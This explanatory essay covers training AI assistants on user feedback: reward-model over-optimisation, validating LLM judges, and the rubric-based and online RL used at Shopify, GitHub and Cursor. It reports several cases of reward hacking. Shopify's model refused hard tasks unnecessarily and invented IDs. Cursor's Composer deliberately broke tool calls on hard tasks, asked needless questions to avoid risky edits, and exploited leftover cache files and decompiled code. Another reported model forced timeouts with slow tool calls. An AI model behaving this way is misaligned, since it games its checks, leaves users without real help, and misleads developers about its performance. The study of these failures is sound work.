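The constant can vary between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they used low scores to find difficult prompts. Longer conversations tended to score lower, so role play and romantic chats were overrepresented in the selection by a factor of four. A fixed helpfulness threshold, as in the proposed constraint, could also be strict for some prompts and lax for others. It would be safer to require each response to score at least as well as the old model's response to the same prompt.

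A classifier trained on hearts can estimate actual rates, but it mixes the effect of the response with the effect of the conversation. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\log\frac{P(s{=}1 \mid x,y)}{P(s{=}0 \mid x,y)} = \log\frac{P(y \mid x, s{=}1)}{P(y \mid x, s{=}0)} + \log\frac{P(s{=}1 \mid x)}{P(s{=}0 \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ includes the earlier conversation. The first term on the right measures how much more common the response is among those that received a heart than among those that didn't. The second measures how readily people in that kind of conversation give hearts, whatever the response. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry score can recover a ratio like the first term, but for preferred versus rejected answers, if the two are drawn independently of each other for each prompt.

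The second term is the same for every response to one prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it can make a classifier look better than it is. If role play gets far more hearts than recipes, a classifier that only recognises the topic could have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing between two recipes. Nie and colleagues found that their models of user signals could rely on the topic in this way.

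Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a developer loses by using single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of annotated pairs, kept one random answer from each and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A classifier trained on these answers was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as they used more data. This probably understates the loss with real reactions, because choosing answers at random made each prompt equally likely to have a positive or a negative label, so the classifier couldn't predict the label from the topic.

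Pairs also have drawbacks. Most users see only one answer, so the developer has to pay annotators or show some users two. Comparisons can't reveal that both answers are bad. If two refund answers both give the wrong deadline, an annotator can still prefer the politer one, whereas a high rate of reopened cases would point to the problem. A single score for each answer also can't match the preferences of people who collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the closest fit, giving most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the data. A developer can therefore use the classifier to find which requests go badly and comparisons to find which answers to them are better.

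### When more training makes the assistant worse

The aggressive version is an example of *over-optimisation*, in which further training against a reward model makes the true result worse. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

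The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). When they generated $n$ responses and chose the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

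For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first formula gives a gold score of 0.8 at $d = 1$, a peak of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and 0 at $d = 5$. At $d = 5$ the language model is no better than before training, even though its proxy score has kept rising.

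Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to training that moves the language model toward responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will favour answers that are much too long. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself, because they show that in a simple model with well-behaved noise, the true score improves less than the proxy score but never declines.

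Larger proxies and more data delayed the fall in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL distance. If this holds for Meta's assistant, the penalty that Han and colleagues used could limit the damage from the Love reward but couldn't make that reward more reliable.

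Later work suggests that the problem isn't specific to this set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem in those methods. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

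Fresh feedback helps reduce overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences, trained the reward model on all the data so far and restarted the policy from the same initial model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though by less each time.

But because these experiments treat the gold model as correct, they don't capture the difference between the labels people give and what they want, a second source of error that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If users of the aggressive version rarely gave hearts to goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, a classifier retrained on their reactions would score those goodbyes lower. If they gave hearts to flattery or confident false answers, retraining would only make the classifier better at predicting those hearts.

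## Building a judge to score what users do not

Ratings are too rare to cover most of a product's traffic, and users' next messages don't cover all of it either. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They rated 0.6% of turns, and a third of their conversations had no next message to read.

When users give no feedback, it is hard to tell whether they were satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* notes that satisfied users often leave without comment, but dissatisfied users may also leave, or start again. A participant in the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026) explained, "I just reprompt it, it's easier." A customer who is given the wrong refund deadline and believes it gives no sign that anything went wrong.

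A judge can score that answer even if the customer never notices the mistake. But the developer has to write down the criteria for a good answer and check that the judge applies them correctly.

### From real failures to written criteria

Staff usually start by reading a random sample of real conversations, noting what went wrong in each, and turning the notes into criteria. Experts then label a fresh sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer compares the experts' labels with the judge's, revises the judge's instructions, and repeats this until the two agree well enough. The judge scores ordinary traffic only after that. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide that draws on work with more than 30 companies, recommends repeating the procedure after any major change to the product. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends 30 labels from a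 specialist rather than 300 from non-experts, though this is advice and not a measured result.

Reading answers comes first because people don't fully know their criteria until they see some. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and selects automatic checks that match the user's own grades. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity had to be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after grading some outputs. Several wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. One gave bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

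Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Their study was small and used early tools, but the drift came from the people grading, so better models wouldn't necessarily remove it. Because of this drift, labels from the start and end of a session may follow different rules, so a developer should settle the criteria on one sample and test the judge on another.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If 5% of answers are failures, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

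$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side passes an answer. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has two product experts separately label 25 random conversations before it builds a judge. It treats a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of around 0.2 as a sign that the criteria are ambiguous. A sample of 25 can expose vague wording, but it is too small to test the finished judge. If 5% of conversations are failures, a sample that size has a 28% chance of containing none.

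### What the flag rate reveals

Suppose the refund shop's judge catches 90% of failures (its *sensitivity*) and clears 80% of good answers (its *specificity*), and 5% of answers are failures. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge gives these verdicts:

| | Failures | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Cleared | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 23.5% of traffic, nearly five times the true failure rate, and only 19% of its flags are right. The flags still help staff find failures, since 235 answers picked at random would contain only about 12 failures. But the shop would gain most from reducing false alarms. If the judge cleared 98% of good answers, it would flag 64 answers, and 70% of those flags would be right.

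The shop can recover the true failure rate $\varphi$ from the flag rate $f$ if it knows the sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$:

$$\varphi = \frac{f - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.235 - 0.2}{0.7} = 0.05$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends this correction and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in $s$ and $c$. If the shop estimated them from 100 failures and 100 good answers, the interval would run from 0 to roughly 15%, no matter how many answers the judge scored. Having experts read 200 random answers would narrow it to about 2% to 8%. When failures are this rare, a judge with so many false alarms is more useful for finding examples than for measuring the rate.

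Comparing versions is even riskier, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Suppose a new version cuts failures to 4% but writes shorter answers, and the judge wrongly flags 23% of its good answers instead of 20%. The flag rate rises to 25.7%. With the old error rates, the formula puts failures at about 8%, so the shop would reject a better model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two models on biology questions. Reusing one model's error rates for the other gave a confident estimate that ranked the worse model higher.

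The remedy is to label some answers from every version. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) did this for five versions of a system. With trusted labels on 5% of the data, its method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Confidence intervals calculated from the raw judge scores never contained the true value.

### Checking the judge against outcomes

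Even a judge that agrees with experts may be scoring things that make no difference to users. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores on seven criteria with whether the client paid, using 60 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service. Payment had a correlation of 0.37 with how fully the consultant drew out the client's needs and 0.35 with pacing, but only 0.02 with remembering earlier details. An equally weighted average of the criteria reached 0.27, because those weakly related to payment diluted the useful ones. The sample is small, and a client who pays hasn't necessarily been well served.

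*GAUGE* (2026) found a similar gap for agents that carry out tasks for customers. Two judges matched people's satisfaction ratings about as well as people matched each other, but satisfaction had almost no relation to whether the agent had completed the task. A judge given the company's policy and the agent's tool calls did better. The refund shop's judge should likewise be given the payment record, because a polite false promise looks fine to a judge that reads only the conversation.

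Developers with a history of A/B tests can check whether their offline scores would have predicted the results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this for an assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and averaged its scores for each version's answers to 4,832 fixed prompts. They used past experiments to fit a formula that predicts the change in engagement from differences in score and three other facts about the versions. They then tested the formula, without changing it, on 113 later comparisons, 68 of which showed a clear change.

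The formula predicted a clear change in 75 comparisons. It was right in 58 and never got the direction wrong. The raw score predicted a clear change in 72, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction. But most of the improvement came from information about whether the new version belonged to a higher or lower capability tier. Between versions of the same tier, which developers compare in most turns of the loop, the formula got 25 of 42 predictions right and the raw score 23 of 40. On another set of comparisons, the five other evaluators that Li and colleagues examined, including model judges, were each right less than half the time.

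*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that collections of past A/B tests consist mostly of wins, so a judge that always prefers the new version scores 75–85% on them. The developer should compare its judge with that simple rule and test it on as many failed changes as it can find.

Some judges track outcomes well. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) found that, in a production advertising system, a judge's ranking of product-selection methods agreed closely with their ranking by sales conversions. But *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that ready-made judges did not reliably predict researchers' satisfaction with a personalised tool, and that giving them more examples didn't help. A developer can't assume that a judge that works for one product will work for another.

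### Shopify's repair loop

Shopify uses a judge to find failures and to train on their repairs. Its assistant, Sidekick, helps merchants run their shops. A related system, the GraphQL agent, writes database queries to answer questions such as "Which products are almost out of stock?" and explains the results.

The judge begins as a rubric, a set of scored criteria covering completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Shopify collects expert labels with detailed reasons, and software revises the judge's instructions based on its mistakes. Shopify also recommends checking whether the judge correctly identifies the winners and losers of past A/B tests, and deliberately making one behaviour worse to confirm that the matching score falls.

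1. The judge scores anonymised conversations from live use and picks out those with low scores.
2. Several advanced reasoning models each write a critique of the failure.
3. An arbiter merges the critiques into one repair hint.
4. The system inserts the hint before the user's message and replays the conversation from there.
5. The judge scores the replay.
6. If the repair passes, it becomes material for reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. If it fails, human experts at Toloka, a labelling company, correct it.

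A smaller model first learns to imitate the repaired conversations, including the reasoning in them. It then produces groups of answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning trains it towards the answers the judge scores highest. Shopify runs the repairs and the training daily, mixing old examples with new ones so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

Shopify reports that the trained model surpasses the frontier model it started with, but gives no figures for quality. It estimates that serving the agent's traffic with a frontier model could cost $27 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its own model. Compressing the agent's standing instructions from about 6,000 tokens to 1,500 cut total response time by 38% in a load test. These savings come from a smaller model and a shorter prompt, so they don't measure what the model learned from its failures.

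Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that revising the instructions for Sidekick's judges raised their agreement with human labellers from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. Toloka reports that the judge for one Sidekick skill, which selects groups of customers, improved from 75% to 89% average accuracy across classes in a month. Toloka's experts labelled the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Shopify's staff checked a sample of the labels every week. Even at 89%, a judge may raise many false alarms. The refund judge in the example above averages 85% on the same measure, and four out of five of its flags are wrong.

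False alarms are a particular problem in this loop because the judge also approves the repairs. If it wrongly marks short answers as incomplete, the critics will propose longer ones, the judge will pass them, and training will teach the model to pad its answers. The experts in step 6 wouldn't see these cases, since they receive only the repairs that fail. To catch them, Shopify would need people to label random conversations and some of the repairs that pass.

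In an earlier attempt at reinforcement learning, Shopify found that the model had learned to avoid hard tasks by explaining why it couldn't help. It also invented IDs, and when a merchant asked for customers with enabled accounts, it searched for customers tagged "enabled". Engineers updated the judges and the automatic syntax checks to recognise these tricks. The judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the quality of whole conversations only matched that of a model trained by imitation. Toloka later still listed unnecessary refusals as one of the two main causes of poor answers in the skills it reviewed.

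### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can be specific to each question. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, usually with a reference answer to work from. For a question about treating a patient with severely acidic blood, for example, an answer had to use the right dosage formula and recommend a safe partial dose. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

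$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Poorly chosen weights can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Suppose a refund rubric gives 5 points for the right deadline, 3 for asking for the order number, 2 for explaining the next step and 1 for politeness. An answer with only the right deadline scores 5/11, or 0.45. An answer with the wrong deadline and everything else scores 6/11, or 0.55, so training would favour it. The shop could prevent this by giving a reward of 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating.

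On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the paper's best method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's rating without a rubric. A smaller experiment separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
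| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Applying generic criteria such as "the response is concise" to every question worked poorly. For the refund shop, this suggests writing the actual deadline for each type of product into the rubric instead of asking the judge whether the answer is accurate.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model scores highly. The best method also scored 7% higher, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions with known answers. This is stronger evidence of real improvement, but the gain is much smaller.

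### GitHub's next-edit grader

GitHub used a judge to score Copilot's next edit suggestions where it had no record of what the programmer wanted. These suggestions predict the next change a programmer will make to existing code. GitHub first trained the model on finished code changes, but the model then tended not to edit unfinished code. Training on recordings of volunteers editing code worked better. But the model couldn't learn what a bad suggestion looks like by imitating good edits, and imitation required examples where the next edit was known.

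GitHub therefore built a grader, a large reasoning model given specific criteria, and used it for reinforcement learning on code that had no recorded next edit. The grader checks whether a suggestion is correct and whether the change is easy to read in the editor. Staff regularly study the model's outputs and update the criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit.

GitHub gives no figure for how well the grader agrees with programmers. It also tests candidates on fixed cases, with its own staff and in A/B tests, and over one summer it tried nearly thirty without finding one good enough to replace the current model. The version it released in November showed suggestions 24.5% less often than its predecessor, had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, and users hid its suggestions 25.6% less often. If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, they accepted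 about 4% fewer in total ($0.755 \times 1.265 \approx 0.96$). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. The release also had shorter prompts and better data, so the figures don't isolate the grader's contribution.

### Judge errors that training exploits

Recent studies disagree about how much judges favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little of this bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found it in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge preferred padded answers and a Claude judge preferred shorter ones. A developer should test its own judge, for example by adding filler to good answers and checking that their scores don't rise.

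Even a tiny bias in the judge can matter in training. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to one prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, but the judge gives the eight long ones 0.81 and the eight short ones 0.80. After rescaling, the long answers get +1 and the short ones −1, the same as eight right and eight wrong answers would get if the judge scored them 1 and 0. Since the answers are equally good, the bias is the entire training signal. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) could reliably reproduce reward hacking by planting known biases in a judge.

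Models can take similar shortcuts with style. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content, to satisfy the criterion "well-organized". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error, each about a third of the total: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer hadn't stated, or accepted the right topic with the wrong details. Splitting a criterion such as "gives the deadline and the return address" into two should reduce the first kind.

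Judges also favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A developer should therefore be wary of using a judge from the same family as the model it is training.

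### Why the release needs a different judge

A model can be over-optimised against a judge as well as against a reward model, and the judge's score can't reveal it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint early in training, and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so a team using it to decide which checkpoint to release would have chosen a worse model.

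With a stronger training judge, the panel rejected only 15–21% of new credits in medicine, and the share didn't grow. Cost is the obstacle to training with a stronger judge. The strong judge that Yang and colleagues used for testing cost twenty times as much as their training judge, so they ran the cheaper one on every training answer and the strong one on test questions every 20 steps. In medicine, the strong judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheaper judge's score climbed to 72%. They note that a fixed bias would shift a judge's scores by a constant, so it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

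Yang and colleagues also reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earned a reward. On science questions, the drop from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best. This change is easy to make, but it doesn't replace an independent test.

The test judge should also get different instructions from the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger training judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A second judge with the same rubric would have missed these losses.

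Developers should keep the test judge fixed while comparing versions of a system. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows that replacing a judge can change the scores of the same answers, so a developer that upgrades its judge should use the new one to rescore the old version of the system too. The paper also shows that repeated votes from one judge add little when its errors are correlated.

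A separate test judge loses some of its independence each time the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints. If engineers try thirty checkpoints and keep the one the judge scores highest, they are also selecting for the judge's mistakes. They can limit this by having experts label new answers from the chosen checkpoint before it goes to a live test.

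## Updating the model while the data is fresh

Cursor's Tab is the simplest example of training directly on live use, because it needs neither a reward model nor a judge. Tab suggests an edit, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Tab can also suggest nothing, which is often the best choice, since the code so far may not show what the programmer wants to do next.

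### When a suggestion is worth showing

Jackson and colleagues explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show suggestions above that threshold and hold back the rest. More generally, if acceptance earns $a$ and rejection costs $b$, a suggestion is worth showing when

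$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A developer who wants a threshold of $\tau$ can set $a = 1-\tau$ and $b = \tau$. The refund shop could use the same rule to decide when its assistant should answer and when it should pass the customer to staff. If the shop wants the assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, it can set the reward to 0.1 for a right answer, −0.9 for a wrong one and 0 for passing the customer on. Tab's actual reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

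Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a second, smaller model to hide weak suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot did this. Its filter used 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. A filter can't improve the suggestions themselves. Cursor instead trained Tab itself, which already had a detailed representation of the code.

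### From rewards to new weights

Cursor uses a *policy gradient* method. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $J$ for its average reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the change in the weights that raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $y$ more likely. The formula multiplies that direction by the reward and averages over the actions the model takes, so actions with positive rewards become more likely and actions with negative rewards become less likely. Engineers can calculate the direction from the model and read the reward from the log, so they don't need to know why programmers accept suggestions.

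Suppose that in one kind of situation, Tab makes a suggestion in 50 of 100 requests, and programmers accept 20 and reject 30. The total reward is $20 \times 0.75 - 30 \times 0.25 = 7.5$, so training makes suggestions more likely there. With 10 acceptances and 40 rejections, the total is −2.5, so training makes suggestions less likely. Tab has to behave somewhat randomly for this to work, because if it never made a suggestion in that situation, there would be no data on whether programmers wanted one.

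The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. If the old rate was 30%, for example, 1,000 suggestions led to 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. The new model would make 790 suggestions, with 303 acceptances and 487 rejections. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions. The new model probably made some better suggestions too, because holding back weak ones could fully explain the result only if programmers would have rejected every suggestion it held back.

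### Why old data misleads

The policy gradient is an average over the current model's actions. As soon as engineers update the weights, their log describes the previous model.

Suppose Tab suggests a certain risky edit in 20% of the relevant requests, programmers nearly always reject it, and training cuts the share to 1%. The log used for that training still contains all the rejections from when the share was 20%. If the engineers train on it again, they will keep heavily penalizing an edit that Tab now rarely suggests, and may suppress useful edits that resemble it. A fresh log would contain a twentieth as many of these rejections, so the penalty would shrink automatically.

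Engineers can correct an old log by multiplying each example by an *importance weight*:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this example the weight is $0.01/0.20 = 0.05$, so each old rejection counts a twentieth as much as a new one. The Decision Service reweights clicks on the same principle, and neither method can recover what would have happened after an action the old model never took.

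The correction becomes unreliable for long text because the ratios for all the tokens multiply. If each token's probability rises by 2%, a 200-token response gets a weight of about 52. If each falls by 2%, the weight is about 0.018. A small but consistent change in style can therefore make one logged response count about 3,000 times as much as another. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses have a weight of 52 and the others have a weight of about 0.5. The standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 37, so the log is about as informative as 37 fresh responses.

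Differences in random directions mostly cancel out over 200 tokens, leaving most weights between about 0.6 and 1.7. But over the 100,000 tokens that a coding agent might write in a long session, even random differences of 2% per token would commonly change the weight by a factor of several hundred.

One remedy, used in a common method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is to limit how much any token's ratio can affect the update. This keeps training stable, but the update no longer follows the exact gradient. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that uses a version of PPO. RLinf couldn't use GRPO, because a live request gets only one response. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on code completion, outscoring a model from the same family with 32 billion weights. But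 RLinf had too few real users, so a language model scored the completions. The experiment shows that training can work with one response per request, but doesn't test whether programmers' reactions are a good enough signal.

Cursor mostly avoids the problem by replacing the data quickly. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in the two hours that a cycle can take. Telling a 40% acceptance rate from a 41% one takes roughly 38,000 suggestions in each group, so Cursor can detect small differences within one cycle. The refund shop, with 1,000 questions a week, would need well over a year to detect a difference that small.

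### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's tasks are longer than Tab's, and users' reactions to them are harder to interpret. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy, because they expect older data to make over-optimisation more likely. Even fresh data is noisy, so they need large batches to see progress.

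Cursor reports three results from A/B testing Composer 1.5: edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. It doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the uncertainty, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. For example, if 10% of conversations originally had a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring this to 9.7%, but a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%. Detecting the smaller change reliably would take about 140,000 conversations with each version, which should be feasible given Cursor's traffic.

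The three results may also be connected. Users may have complained less partly because Composer was faster. And if the first figure is the share of Composer's edits that persist, it could have risen because Composer attempted fewer difficult edits, which Cursor's reward encouraged at one point.

### How missing failures reward bad behaviour

A small calculation shows why Composer learned to break tool calls deliberately on hard tasks. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at such a task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of

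$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

Cursor at first discarded attempts with a broken tool call, so they affected the weights as if their reward were 0. Training this way discourages genuine attempts at hard tasks but not broken calls, so broken calls become relatively more likely. Under Cursor's fix, a broken call gets a reward of −1, which makes even a genuine attempt with a 20% chance of success better than a broken call.

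Many training methods subtract the average reward from each example's reward, which strengthens the incentive. Leaving out an example then has the same effect as giving it an average score, so training favors a broken call over a genuine attempt at any task where the model is likely to score below average.

Leaving out failures can also raise the recorded success rate while the product gets worse. Suppose Composer receives 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. When it genuinely attempts them all, it completes 54 of the easy tasks and 8 of the hard ones, a success rate of 62%. If it instead breaks a tool call on every hard task and Cursor discards those attempts, the recorded success rate rises to 90%, although Composer completes only 54 of the 100 tasks.

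At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Feng described a similar problem in simulated training. The developers limited how long each attempt could run and dropped attempts that timed out. A model facing a hard task could avoid a score of zero by making many slow tool calls in quick succession until the attempt timed out.

Counting every failure also causes problems, though. In another training run that Feng described, network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail, and the model's responses grew shorter although the reward had no penalty for length. If any failed call ruined the attempt, a task with 5 calls would avoid failure 59% of the time and one with 20 calls only 12% of the time. A developer should therefore keep failures that the model could have caused, including timeouts, and exclude only those it couldn't have caused, such as a server outage.

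Composer also exploited its reward by asking needless questions to put off risky edits, because a question carried no penalty. Tab's reward similarly gives 0 for showing nothing. But a programmer can keep typing when Tab shows nothing, while a Composer user who has asked for work now has to answer a question.

A small penalty for each question could discourage Composer from asking needlessly. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it. If there is a 45% chance that the user keeps it, the edit has an expected reward of −0.1, so asking is better when questions carry no penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, making the edit is better. If the chance is only 20%, the edit's expected reward is −0.6, and asking is still better. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they changed the reward to stop the needless questions.

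### What Cursor did next

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* emphasises simulated tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many as it did for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a software project and the model has to rebuild it, with the project's own tests supplying the reward. These tasks led to new reward hacks. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the beginning of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

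Cursor also introduced a method for correcting particular mistakes in long sessions, where a single final reward gives little information about individual steps. For example, a model might try to use a tool that doesn't exist, then recover and complete the task after hundreds of other calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the message containing the mistake. It then trains the model to match the changed probabilities without seeing the hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses a user's reply in much the same way, but with Cursor's method the developer can write the hint and choose where it goes.

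The post on Composer 2.5 doesn't mention training on live use, though this doesn't show that Cursor has stopped. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes two loops. The outer loop turns user feedback into better training data and compares checkpoints in A/B tests. The inner loop creates harder tasks and tests. Cursor expects the largest speed-ups in the inner loop, because engineers can run many experiments at once without waiting for users. So even at the company with the best-documented live training, user feedback supplements simulated training.

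### Learning from what users write

Tab can learn from rejections because the obvious alternative is to show nothing. A chat assistant whose answer is rejected could have given countless other answers, but the user's next message can help narrow them down.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul et al., 2024) tested this in repeated rounds of live use. In each game, a person and a model looked at the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select. People naturally wrote things like "good" or "try again" as they played. After each round, the original version of the model read these messages and labelled each of the player model's actions as positive or negative. The researchers then retrained the player model on all the data so far and used it in the next round.

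The model won 31% of games at first and 82% after six rounds of retraining. Chen and colleagues redeployed the original model at the end to check whether people had become better at giving instructions. The original model won 33%, so nearly all of the improvement came from training.

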